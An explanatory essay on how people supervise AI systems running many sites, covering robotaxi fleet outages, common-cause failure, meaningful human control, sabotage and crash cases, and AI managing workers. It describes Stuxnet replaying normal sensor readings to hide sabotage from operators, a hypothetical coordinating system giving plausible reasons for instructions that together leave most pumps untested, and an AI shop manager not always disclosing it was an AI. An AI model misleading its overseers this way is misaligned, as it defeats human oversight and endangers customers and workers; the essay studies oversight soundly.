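Adding sites to relieve a supervisor's boredom mostly produces more calls, and the worst problems may not produce a call at all. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *handover*, in which a person takes over because the AI has failed or reached its limits, from *error detection*, in which a person has to recognise that a running system is doing the wrong thing. Fan-out estimates mainly count handovers. A coordinating system that schedules the pumps for day 21 instead of day 12 sends no request for help.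 If the supervisor also spends one minute, twice in each cycle, checking that an apparently healthy machine is doing the right job, each machine takes 4 minutes of her time in every 22, and she can look after only 5.

Loss of manual skill takes longer to show. Cummings and Mitchell list it among the drawbacks of even partial automation. Automation takes away the routine cases on which people would practise. A planner who used to write the schedules for all three pump plants may have to write one by hand when the system fails, after two years of approving its plans. If lack of practice doubles her interaction time from 2 minutes to 4, the simple formula gives 6 machines instead of 11. The company could have its planners write a schedule by hand every month and compare it with the system's, though this would take some of the staff time that automation was meant to save. The experiments above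 were too short to measure how fast such skills fade.

### Why averages mislead

*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots difficult tasks, uses timings from a single robot on four tasks to calculate how busy one operator would be with ten such robots. The results range from 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the operator's time. The paper includes a warning that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". At 30.8 per cent, the operator has nothing to do for most of the day, but if alerts arrive at random moments, he will already be busy for about three in ten of them.

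A large team copes better with random bunching of requests, because its members are rarely all busy by chance. An event that makes many machines need help at once can still overwhelm it. Waymo, for example, had 70 agents and 3,000 cars in February 2026. It has not disclosed how often its cars need help, so this example assumes an invented rate of one request per car per hour, and that an agent needs 45 seconds to answer each request.

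If each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, the fleet makes 50 requests a minute. At 0.75 minutes per request, that keeps 37.5 agents busy on average. The fan-out formula gives the same result, since a neglect time of 59.25 minutes and an interaction time of 0.75 minutes mean one agent can serve 80 cars. Seventy agents can answer about 93 requests a minute, so Waymo seems to have almost twice the capacity it needs.

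| Request rate | Requests per minute | Agents needed | Requests waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 37.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Twice normal | 100 | 75 | 67 | 43 seconds |
| Five times normal | 250 | 187.5 | 1,567 | 17 minutes |

At five times the normal rate, 250 requests arrive each minute and agents answer 93, so the backlog grows by about 157 a minute. Even if the surge ended after ten minutes, the agents would need another 36 minutes to catch up, because they can answer only 43 more requests a minute than normally arrive.

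The real figures could be better than this, because a car that is already waiting makes no new request, so the backlog would grow more slowly as more of the fleet got stuck. Waymo also says that its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers. But the figures could also be worse. The 70 agents Waymo counts include the event response team, which has other work in an emergency. Agents may need more than 45 seconds to understand a strange scene, and a stopped car can block others, which then ask for help too.

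### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's fleet went through a surge like this in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025. The power failed at about 1.09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). *Waymos Just Gave Up When a Blackout Took Down San Francisco’s Traffic* (Ismail, 2025) attributes the blackouts to a substation fire that left about 130,000 homes and businesses without power. Traffic lights went dark on major roads, police directed traffic by hand, and the city advised residents to stay at home. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

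Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of what happened next. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, a car sends a request for an agent to confirm that it may go, a check Waymo had introduced out of caution in its early days. With so many signals out, many cars sent requests at once and a backlog formed, so some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Fortune (2025) described videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended the service that evening, directed its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to their depots in waves.

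The 7,000 crossings alone don't seem to explain the backlog. If every crossing had needed a 45-second check and the checks had been spread evenly over five hours, there would have been about 23 requests a minute, enough to occupy about 18 agents. Waymo should have coped easily with that, unless it had far fewer staff in December than the 70 it reported two months later. The requests must therefore have been much more bunched, slower to answer or more numerous than this, or few agents were free to take them. Waymo's account doesn't include figures that would show which of these happened.

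Lost connections may also have played a part. Axios reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks and presents the incident as a warning about robotaxis that lose contact with their remote staff. Waymo's explanation mentions only the spike in requests. A bystander can't tell whether a stopped car has lost its connection or is waiting in the queue for an agent, but the difference matters to the company because hiring more agents would help only the cars in the queue.

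Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case. The fan-out formula's independence assumption fails in this situation, and it would fail more often with linked factories.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He seems to be right, because the cars could mostly cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo had kept a precautionary checking rule under which hundreds of cars could call on the same group of people at once. Waymo says the rule had worked in smaller outages, but a small outage leaves most of that group free, so those successes are weak evidence that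 the rule would work in a large one. Cummings, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), concluded that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance.

Smart Cities Dive reported that by 5 January 2026 Waymo was rolling out an update that tells its cars about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Reducing the number of requests makes more sense than hiring enough people for the worst day. On the invented figures, a fivefold surge needs 188 agents, most of whom would sit idle the rest of the year. However, the update means fewer human checks at dark junctions, and it deals only with power cuts. The next event that affects many cars at once may cause a different problem, as the flooded streets did in May.

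### How likely is a shared failure?

The power cut reached the cars from outside, but a common-cause failure can also start in the software, the network or the plan that the sites share. Engineers often estimate its likelihood with the *beta-factor model*. The model divides each site's faults into those that affect it alone and those that affect every site together. Beta (β) is the shared fraction. If each site has a probability p of a fault in a given year, then:

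probability that a shared fault stops all sites = β × p

Suppose each of the three pump plants has a 1 per cent chance of a fault in a year, and a tenth of those faults are shared by all three. The chance that all three fail together is 0.1 × 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent. If the faults were entirely independent, the chance that all three plants had one in the same year would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, and the chance of all three on the same day would be far smaller. The shared faults therefore make a total failure at least a thousand times more likely. With ten plants, independent faults would almost never stop all of them together, but the shared risk would still be 0.1 per cent, so building more plants doesn't reduce it.

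When the plants share a cause of faults, each still has a 1 per cent chance of a fault in a year. The chance that the supervisor gets at least one call falls slightly, from 2.97 to 2.77 per cent, because some faults now coincide. The average number of calls stays the same, so a company that sets its staffing by that average would have no reason to notice the difference until all three plants stopped together.

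The model is crude because it assumes that a shared fault always hits every site, when a real one might hit two out of three. Beta is also hard to estimate. Engineers can use failure records for familiar equipment, but a new coordinating system has none. The tenth in this example is only an illustration, and it would be far too low for some faults. Beta is close to 1 for a misread due date in a shared plan, and it may be nearly as high for training flaws in copies of one model. Companies can lower beta by using different suppliers or separate networks, or by updating one site before the others, although each of these makes a common system less convenient.

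### The Wuhan stoppage

Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had a failure of this kind in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. Police began to receive reports at 8.57 p.m. that its cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted by Reuters (2026) said that at least 100 cars were affected. The police attributed it to a "system failure", which could mean a fault in the cars' software, in Baidu's central computers or in the network between them. The cause was still under investigation the next day.

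The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026) describes videos in which passengers called customer service from inside stalled cars and nobody answered. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that some passengers were stranded for hours. Customer service is a different job from remote assistance, but a company normally staffs both for ordinary demand, so either can be overwhelmed when many cars stall at once.

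Apollo Go also sent staff to the scene alongside the traffic authorities. Mobile crews are easier to overwhelm than remote agents because they have to travel between cars. If ten crews had each needed 20 minutes per car, 100 cars would have taken more than three hours. Many of the waiting cars in San Francisco needed only an answer from a remote agent, but police in Wuhan described the cars there as unable to move. If the fault stopped those cars from acting on instructions, no number of remote agents could have helped.

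After the Baidu outage, China suspended new licences for *level-four* vehicles, which operate without a human driver in defined areas, and required local governments to strengthen their safety reviews. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) lists Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide among the companies affected.

### Giving many sites one answer

When many sites send the same question for the same reason, a supervisor could answer it once for all of them. In San Francisco, one message confirming to every car that the power was out and the signals were dark might have removed much of the queue. Waymo's later update does something similar automatically.

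Commanding machines in groups is also the main way to supervise large numbers of them on an ordinary day. Perkins's (2025) dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, concludes from three experiments that group commands are necessary with many machines, but that the operator sees less of each machine and has less control over it. A group answer also spreads mistakes. In Austin, one agent's wrong answer sent one car past a school bus, and applying that answer to every car near a school that morning could have sent many of them past buses. Group answers are therefore safest for facts that someone can check independently, such as a power cut confirmed by the electricity company, and for commands that do little harm if they are unnecessary.

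The pump manufacturer could use one group command to bring all three plants to a safe state, but it would still have to restart them individually. Suppose the coordinating system fails one morning and each restart takes the only supervisor 40 minutes. The last plant then waits 80 minutes before she begins on it. She should start with Plant 2, which has to work every day until the deadline, while Plant 1 is two days ahead. The stock of housings gives Plant 1 a kind of neglect time, since she can leave it stopped for a while without delaying the order. She can only use that time if she knows about the stock, and she normally gets that information from the coordinating system that has failed.

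## Does a person on site have meaningful control?

Suppose the pump manufacturer keeps one worker at Plant 1 overnight. He can hear the machines, open a guard and reach a stop button within seconds. A remote supervisor can do none of this. But he has never seen the plan that links his plant to the other two, and nobody has told him who is waiting for the 60 housings. Whether he has meaningful control depends on how control is defined.

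### Control over the whole arrangement

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that it still has no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a philosophical definition from a theory of when people are responsible for their everyday actions. The definition has two conditions, tracking and tracing.

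A system meets the *tracking* condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, and would still respond correctly if these were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A coordinating system can also be right by luck. Plant 1 makes 60 housings a day because a customer wants 600 pumps by day 12. To test for tracking, the manager could ask whether the plan would change if the customer cancelled or the loading bay flooded. If it wouldn't, the system fails the condition, even though today's plan matches her wishes.

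The condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. A plan could fit the manager's reasons perfectly but not reflect the worker's complaint that the pace leaves no time to clean the machine. Meeting the condition also doesn't make a system good. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack has the weapon under control, and is to blame for the attack because of that control.

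The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The pump manufacturer could easily end up in that position if the software supplier's engineers know that the coordinating system plans badly when two machines fail together, while the production manager who answers for the plans believes it can handle any breakdown.

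Neither condition requires anyone to be at the plant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a person can be in control from a distance and through technology, and that being present or "in the loop" is not enough. The manufacturer could therefore have proper control over Plant 1 when it is empty, or lack it even when the plant is fully staffed. The conditions apply to the whole arrangement, so they reveal little about what the night worker himself can do.

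### What one overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an individual is effective at it if and only if four conditions hold.

*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A person with a broken stop button, or in a workplace that ignores objections by default, has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". *Epistemic access* is knowing enough about the situation, including which actions are available and what each would do. *Self-control* is the ability to decide on any of those actions and carry it through. A person may lose it through exhaustion or because the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other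 people's interests.

On this account, moral responsibility also requires the first three conditions, so someone who lacks one of them is not morally responsible for failing to prevent the harm, whatever their job description says. All four conditions are matters of degree. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough, because the answer differs between a factory robot and a university admissions tool.

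Few factory workers want an accident, but the condition on intentions can still fail if they have reasons not to stop the line. By GE Appliances' figures for a halted assembly line, a ten-minute precautionary stop costs $3,000 to $5,000, and the person who pressed the button may have to explain stopping it when nothing was wrong. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report whenever they override a system may choose not to override it. They also warn of role conflicts, which a shift leader would face if the company judged him on both safety and daily output. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), designers can't rule out conflicting interests, but can make good intentions more likely by making the job motivating.

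### What the worker knows and what the supervisor knows

At the pump manufacturer, a safety manager could turn the two accounts into questions for the night worker at Plant 1 and for the remote supervisor.

| Condition | For the worker at Plant 1 | For the remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Does the button stop the machine whatever the coordinating system commands, and may he press it without permission? | Can she halt the shared plan, or only one plant at a time? |
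| Epistemic access | Can he recognise a failing machine without looking at a screen? Does he know what a stop would do to the other plants? | Could she tell a healthy plant from one that only reports healthy values? |
| Self-control | Is he rested, and free to leave his other tasks? | Can she attend to Plant 1 while Plant 3 is calling? |
| Fitting intentions | Does he lose a bonus if the plant makes 50 housings? | Does anyone count her stops against her? |
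| Tracking | If he reports a danger, does the plan change? | If the customer changes the date, do all three plants get new instructions? |
| Tracing | Does he know what the system cannot do, and that stopping the machine is his job? | Does she know this about the plan, and who answers for it at night? |

The two people are both likely to lack epistemic access, but to different facts. Suppose that at 2 a.m. on day 4 a spindle bearing at Plant 1 starts to grind, though the vibration sensor still reads within its limits. The worker hears it. He could stop the machine, but he thinks this would make the customer's order late, so he decides to let it run until the day shift. The supervisor can see from the plan that Plant 1 could lose a whole day without harm. It would finish on day 11 instead of day 10, and the last 60 housings would still reach Plant 2 for the morning of day 12. But she can't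 hear the bearing, so she has no reason to stop anything. If either of them knew both facts, they would stop the machine at once. Instead, it runs until the bearing fails, which could delay production by several days.

Workers at Plant 2 don't know that their plant has no spare day, so one who stops the line for something that could safely wait may make the order late without realizing it.

The worker can't detect a mistake in the plan itself, such as the misread due date, however carefully he looks. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or halts a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over many tasks and changes the system. Systemic oversight often needs aggregate data from days or weeks of operation, which a person at one machine doesn't have.

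Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for one risk, but only if each of them meets all the conditions. They leave out groups whose members each meet only some, although they say the definition could be adapted. Such groups are the norm when one system runs several plants, and control then depends partly on the phone link between the worker and the supervisor. That link can fail, as it did between BHP's track crew and its controller in Perth.

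A company could remove some of the worker's uncertainty by telling him how long his plant can stop before it delays the order. On day 4, Plant 1 can stop for 24 hours. It would be best to print this limit with the day's instructions, so that he still has it if the coordinating system fails.

### Ukraine, 2015

Three well-investigated failures show how some conditions for meaningful control can be met while others are not. None involved an AI coordinating several sites, and two were deliberate attacks. Investigators study failures far more often than quiet successes, so these cases can show how having a person on site helps or fails to help, but not how often.

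On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and disconnected substations remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2016). The attackers also overwrote the software in devices that relay commands to the substations, so the companies could not switch everything back on from their control rooms. Crews drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. Power returned within one to six hours, according to Kim Zetter's Wired article *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (2016).

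Zetter also describes an operator in one of the control rooms who watched the cursor move on its own across his screen and open breakers. His mouse had no effect. The attackers then logged him out, and he could not log back in because they had changed his password. He was awake, understood what was happening and wanted to prevent it, so he met three of the conditions. He lacked causal power because all his controls worked through the computers that the attackers had taken over.

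The crews had causal power because they could still work the substations' breakers by hand. They did not need to be there when the attack began, so the case is better evidence for keeping manual controls, and people who can use them, than for stationing someone at every site. The crews limited the harm but did not prevent it. Hand operation is also labour-intensive. According to Zetter, the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later, and staff still had to operate breakers manually. She adds that many American grid control systems lack this manual backup, so the Ukrainian companies recovered partly thanks to a feature that other companies had given up.

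This would be harder to do in a factory. A breaker is either open or closed, and most breakers should be closed after a power cut. The worker at Plant 1 could put his machine into a safe state by hand, but he could not work out on his own what all three plants should do next.

### Natanz

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably in 2009 and 2010, by infecting the site controllers that ran them. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that about that many had broken. This is an estimate by outsiders, and ordinary breakdowns may account for some of the losses.

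The German control-systems engineer Ralph Langner analyzed the Stuxnet code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) and found two methods of attack. The earlier one recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them to the control room in a loop while it closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. The later one sped the rotors up from about 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes, and on another occasion slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up. During these changes, it suspended the normal control program, so the operators' screens kept showing the last normal speed.

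Natanz had staff on site, and they presumably wanted the centrifuges to survive. They had the causal power to shut the machines down, but without epistemic access to what was happening, they had no reason to use it. Although they were closer to the machines than any remote supervisor, they knew no more than one would have as long as they relied on the screens. The earlier of the two methods is more worrying for other industries, because Langner found that it targeted the system meant to protect the centrifuges from faults.

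Sound was one source of information in the building that did not pass through the site controllers. Langner points out that experienced staff could have heard so many rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection in the hall. Nobody knows whether they would have drawn the right conclusion from the noise. But the night worker at Plant 1 who hears a bearing grind has this same source of information, which the supervisor lacks, and he loses it if the company moves him to a quiet office with a copy of her display.

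An accidental fault can mislead staff in the same way. If a sensor freezes at a normal value, the screen keeps showing that value even after conditions change.

### Tempe, 2018

The third case is closer to the subject than the other two because it involves an automated vehicle, though only one car rather than a fleet. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

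| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console, where her phone is |
| 5.6 seconds | The software detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | It reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and ignores her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognises an emergency, but holds back from braking for one second |
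| 1 second | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 seconds | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. Uber had built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the operator to intervene during that second, but the car did not signal when the pause began.

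Vasquez had causal power, since the wheel and brakes worked and she could have taken over at any time. She could also have known enough. The streetlights were on, nothing blocked her view, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and prevent the crash. But she was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Once she looked up, she had about one second, but the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop.

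It is less clear whether she failed the condition of self-control or of fitting intentions. She chose to play the video, which suggests the problem was her intentions. But the NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Sterz and colleagues accept both explanations of such carelessness. The choice matters because a company that sees only bad intentions will discipline the person, whereas one that sees a predictable loss of attention will redesign the job.

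An event earlier in the same trip supports redesign. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted Vasquez that its software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. So she could manage a handover when the car alerted her. The failure in the crash was in error detection, which Gaube and colleagues treat as more demanding. Uber had made this her job without giving her much help to do it.

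Uber's decisions in the months before the crash made matters worse. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two operators to one. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or reduced the speed of impact. With it off, Vasquez had to do the emergency braking herself.

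When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car and left the Volvo's braking system on. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Nobody could sit in the driver's seat for more than four hours a shift. These changes are sensible, though the NTSB's report doesn't measure how much they improved operators' attention. Uber's old rules had already required operators to keep their hands hovering above the wheel. Waymo's safety drivers in Philadelphia work under a similar rule. The Tempe crash is a reason to ask how a company checks that its drivers follow it.

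### Who takes the blame?

Ben Green objects to the rules that put people in such positions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policy documents that call for such oversight and argues that people mostly cannot provide it. They accept wrong outputs because they trust the system, or override correct ones because they trust their own judgment. In his view, requiring oversight then does harm, because it reassures the public and makes it acceptable to use a flawed system that an agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. Green would reverse the burden of proof so that, as Sterz and colleagues summarise him, institutions must show evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on their oversight.

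Green is writing mainly about decisions such as whether to release a defendant, where a judge who sees a risk score has no way to check it that day. The worker at Plant 1, however, can check the size of a housing with a gauge. Green's first premise is therefore weaker for physical faults at one machine, though it applies almost fully to the plan. If a law required a human overseer at every plant, the manufacturer could satisfy it with three night workers, none of whom could detect a wrong delivery date, and then call its coordinating system supervised.

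In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator nearest to an accident to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator absorbs the blame, even if he or she had little control over what happened, and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

The legal outcome in Tempe looks a lot like this. In 2019, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The NTSB had also named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash,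 but it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

Still, Tempe is an imperfect example of Elish's point. The blame Vasquez received was lopsided, but she could have prevented the death by watching the road. The night worker with the grinding bearing would be a better example. After the breakdown, his manager could truthfully say that the worker heard the noise, had a stop button and didn't press it. But an inquiry that looked only at the button would miss that he lacked epistemic access, by the standard of Sterz and colleagues, because the company never told him that a stop would have cost nothing.

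People in such a position may not feel responsible either. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. Factory workers who answer to a manager may feel differently. But the result suggests that writing a worker's name on a form isn't enough to create the awareness that the tracing condition requires, and that the company also has to give the worker a real choice.

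Both arguments are compatible with the view that people on site prevent harm when a company equips them properly. The Ukrainian crews restored power because they had controls that did not depend on the computers. Vasquez took over promptly when the car alerted her. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on human oversight as mixed overall, but they cite studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and others in which practice with deliberate faults made people better at spotting real ones. A defender of on-site staff can therefore accept Green's demand for evidence. A factory can meet that demand more easily than a court, because it can stage a fault and see what the worker does.

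### When presence adds control

A person on site adds control if they can stop the machine by a route that the coordinating system cannot block, and can learn the machine's condition from something other than the system's own screens, such as an independent instrument or the sound of the machine. The danger also has to develop slowly enough for them to act. A bearing may grind for hours before it fails, but a robot arm can injure someone before the person on site has decided what to do, so in such cases the safety layer has to act without them. They also need permission to stop the machine when in doubt, without being penalized if the doubt proves unfounded.

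A person on site can observe a failure but lacks meaningful control if the fault lies in a shared plan he never sees, if his display shows the same telemetry as the remote supervisor's, or if his stop button sends a request to the coordinating system instead of cutting the power. He can still call the supervisor or explain afterwards what happened. The two of them together may have meaningful control if the supervisor answers and can act on what he says, but not if the line is dead or the supervisor is busy with another plant.

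The manufacturer could find out which of these it has. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, but serious accidents are so rare at any one plant that the company would learn faster from a drill. One night, without warning, it could send Plant 1 an instruction that is harmless but plainly wrong, such as an order for housings in a size that no pump uses. If the worker doesn't notice, he lacks knowledge or attention. If he notices and goes along with it, he may think that objecting isn't his job, or fear the consequences. If he presses stop and the machine keeps running, the fault is in the equipment. The company should repeat the drill with a wrong delivery date. The worker will almost certainly miss that error, so the company would learn that someone else has to check the dates.

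## What changes when the AI gives the workers their orders?

In a drill, the night worker's role is to check the coordinating system, but on an ordinary night the system may also check him. It can decide which job he does next and how long it should take, send him a reason, and record how well he did it. The system then directs him as it directs the milling machine, and if he objects, his objection may appear in the data only as lost time.

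*Algorithmic management* means using software to do work that managers normally do. The European Union's *Platform Work Directive* (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) lists allocating tasks, setting working hours, giving instructions, evaluating work and providing incentives as examples of such work. Delivery and taxi apps have managed people this way for years, and in some forecasts AI-directed labour is a stage in the growth of AI-run industry. Site staff who take orders from an AI depend on it for their tasks, much of their information and perhaps their pay, which makes it harder for them to act as a check on it.

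### Three reasonable instructions

Suppose the customer orders another 600 pumps, but wants them in ten working days instead of twelve. Plant 2 again starts two days after Plant 1, so each has eight days of production instead of ten and must make 75 a day instead of 60. Normally, Plant 1 tests every housing for cracks, and Plant 2 runs every finished pump under pressure with one of Plant 3's hoses attached. To save time, the coordinating system sends each plant one change.

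| Who receives it | Instruction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| The worker at Plant 1 | Skip the crack test | Plant 2 tests the finished pumps |
| An assembler at Plant 2 | Test one pump in ten | Plant 1 tests the housings |
| A packer at Plant 3 | Send the hoses straight to the customer | Plant 2 has enough hoses for its tests |

Each reason matches what the worker knows about the other plants, and an experienced manager might approve any one of the changes. Together, the changes leave nine in ten pumps untested. If 2 per cent of the housings have cracks, 12 of the 600 pumps are faulty. Testing one in ten would catch about one of them, and about 11 would reach the customer.

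The reasons make the mistake harder to catch, because they answer the question a careful worker would ask. Suppose the worker at Plant 1 is uneasy and tests the housings anyway. He makes 60 a day, and the system records him as 20 per cent below target. After a week, he may well stop testing.

Having a human approve the instructions at each plant would not solve the problem either, since the three production managers could each approve their own instruction for the same reasons as the workers. Someone who knows which tests a pump needs, whatever the deadline, has to read all three instructions together before they go out.

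### What people under such systems report

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI at work. Five had systems that in effect managed people: two crew members at a chain, a supply chain analyst, a recruiting director and a marketing manager. These five could follow the system without explaining themselves, but had to justify departing from it. The recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

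The supply chain analyst complained that when people ignore the system, "it breaks everything for everyone else." Lee and colleagues explain this partly by noting that managers see how the tasks depend on each other, while workers mostly see their own. The analyst has a point, because a worker at Plant 2 who quietly changes the day's work could make the whole order late. But the same argument would discourage the worker at Plant 1 from testing the housings.

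Workers still had some discretion. One crew member said that when someone came in to check whether they were following the system, they followed it for a while and then went back to what they preferred. Lee and colleagues also cite research on warehouse workers who get around performance measures while appearing to comply. Such resistance may make a shift more bearable, but the company doesn't learn what was wrong with the instruction. If the worker at Plant 1 tests the housings and logs the time as cleaning, the next plan will be based on false figures.

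Five interviews can show that these things happen, but not how often, and none of the five interviewees operated factory machines. Delivery riders are a much larger group, and software has managed them for longer. Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026) cites a French survey of more than 1,000 riders in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses. In a German study, riders averaged almost one traffic accident a year, while those who had just started averaged about five. In Human Rights Watch's own research in the United States and a dozen other countries, some workers said that bonuses, ratings and similar incentives pushed them to accept unsafe orders.

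The directive's preamble states that algorithmic direction makes work faster and shrinks the gaps in it. This is plausible, but the riders' figures don't measure this effect. Low pay alone would make people ride long hours, and new riders have more accidents partly because they are new. Measuring the software's effect would require comparing similar riders with and without it. The testimony about unsafe orders is more relevant to supervision, because it describes people who were formally allowed to refuse but felt they couldn't afford to.

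### A shop and a café with AI managers

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, has put agents in charge of staff. Its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 under an agent called Luna. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, advertised the jobs and offered some applicants work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only if applicants asked. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

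In August Andon Labs reported that Luna had dismissed a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it only gave warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for the policy and assess the worker. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only when asked to think harder about whether the worker suited the job. People at Andon Labs reviewed that recommendation and carried it out.

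The headlines about an AI firing a human overstated Luna's role. The human review was also less independent than it sounds, because the company that approved the second answer had pressed for it. The dismissal may well have been fair, but a factory manager could misuse the same procedure by asking the system repeatedly until it recommended what he wanted, then citing that recommendation.

Luna's evaluations were also erratic. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes an employee who said in July that they would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged "no issue". Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, concludes from the experiment that an AI boss is not more ruthless than a human one. One small shop is weak evidence for that. Ynet News' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* also reports that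 other workers called working under an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting".

In June, two doctors wanted to buy something from the shop while Luna was offline. The Next Web reports that the employee there could not take cash, cards or any other payment because nobody had authorised the staff to do so. The employee was willing to help and could see what the customers wanted. Factory workers could be just as unable to act when the coordinating system is offline if the company lets that system hold every permission.

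Staff at the company's café in Stockholm had more success. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona, the agent in charge, which ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later displayed Mona's odder purchases to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame".

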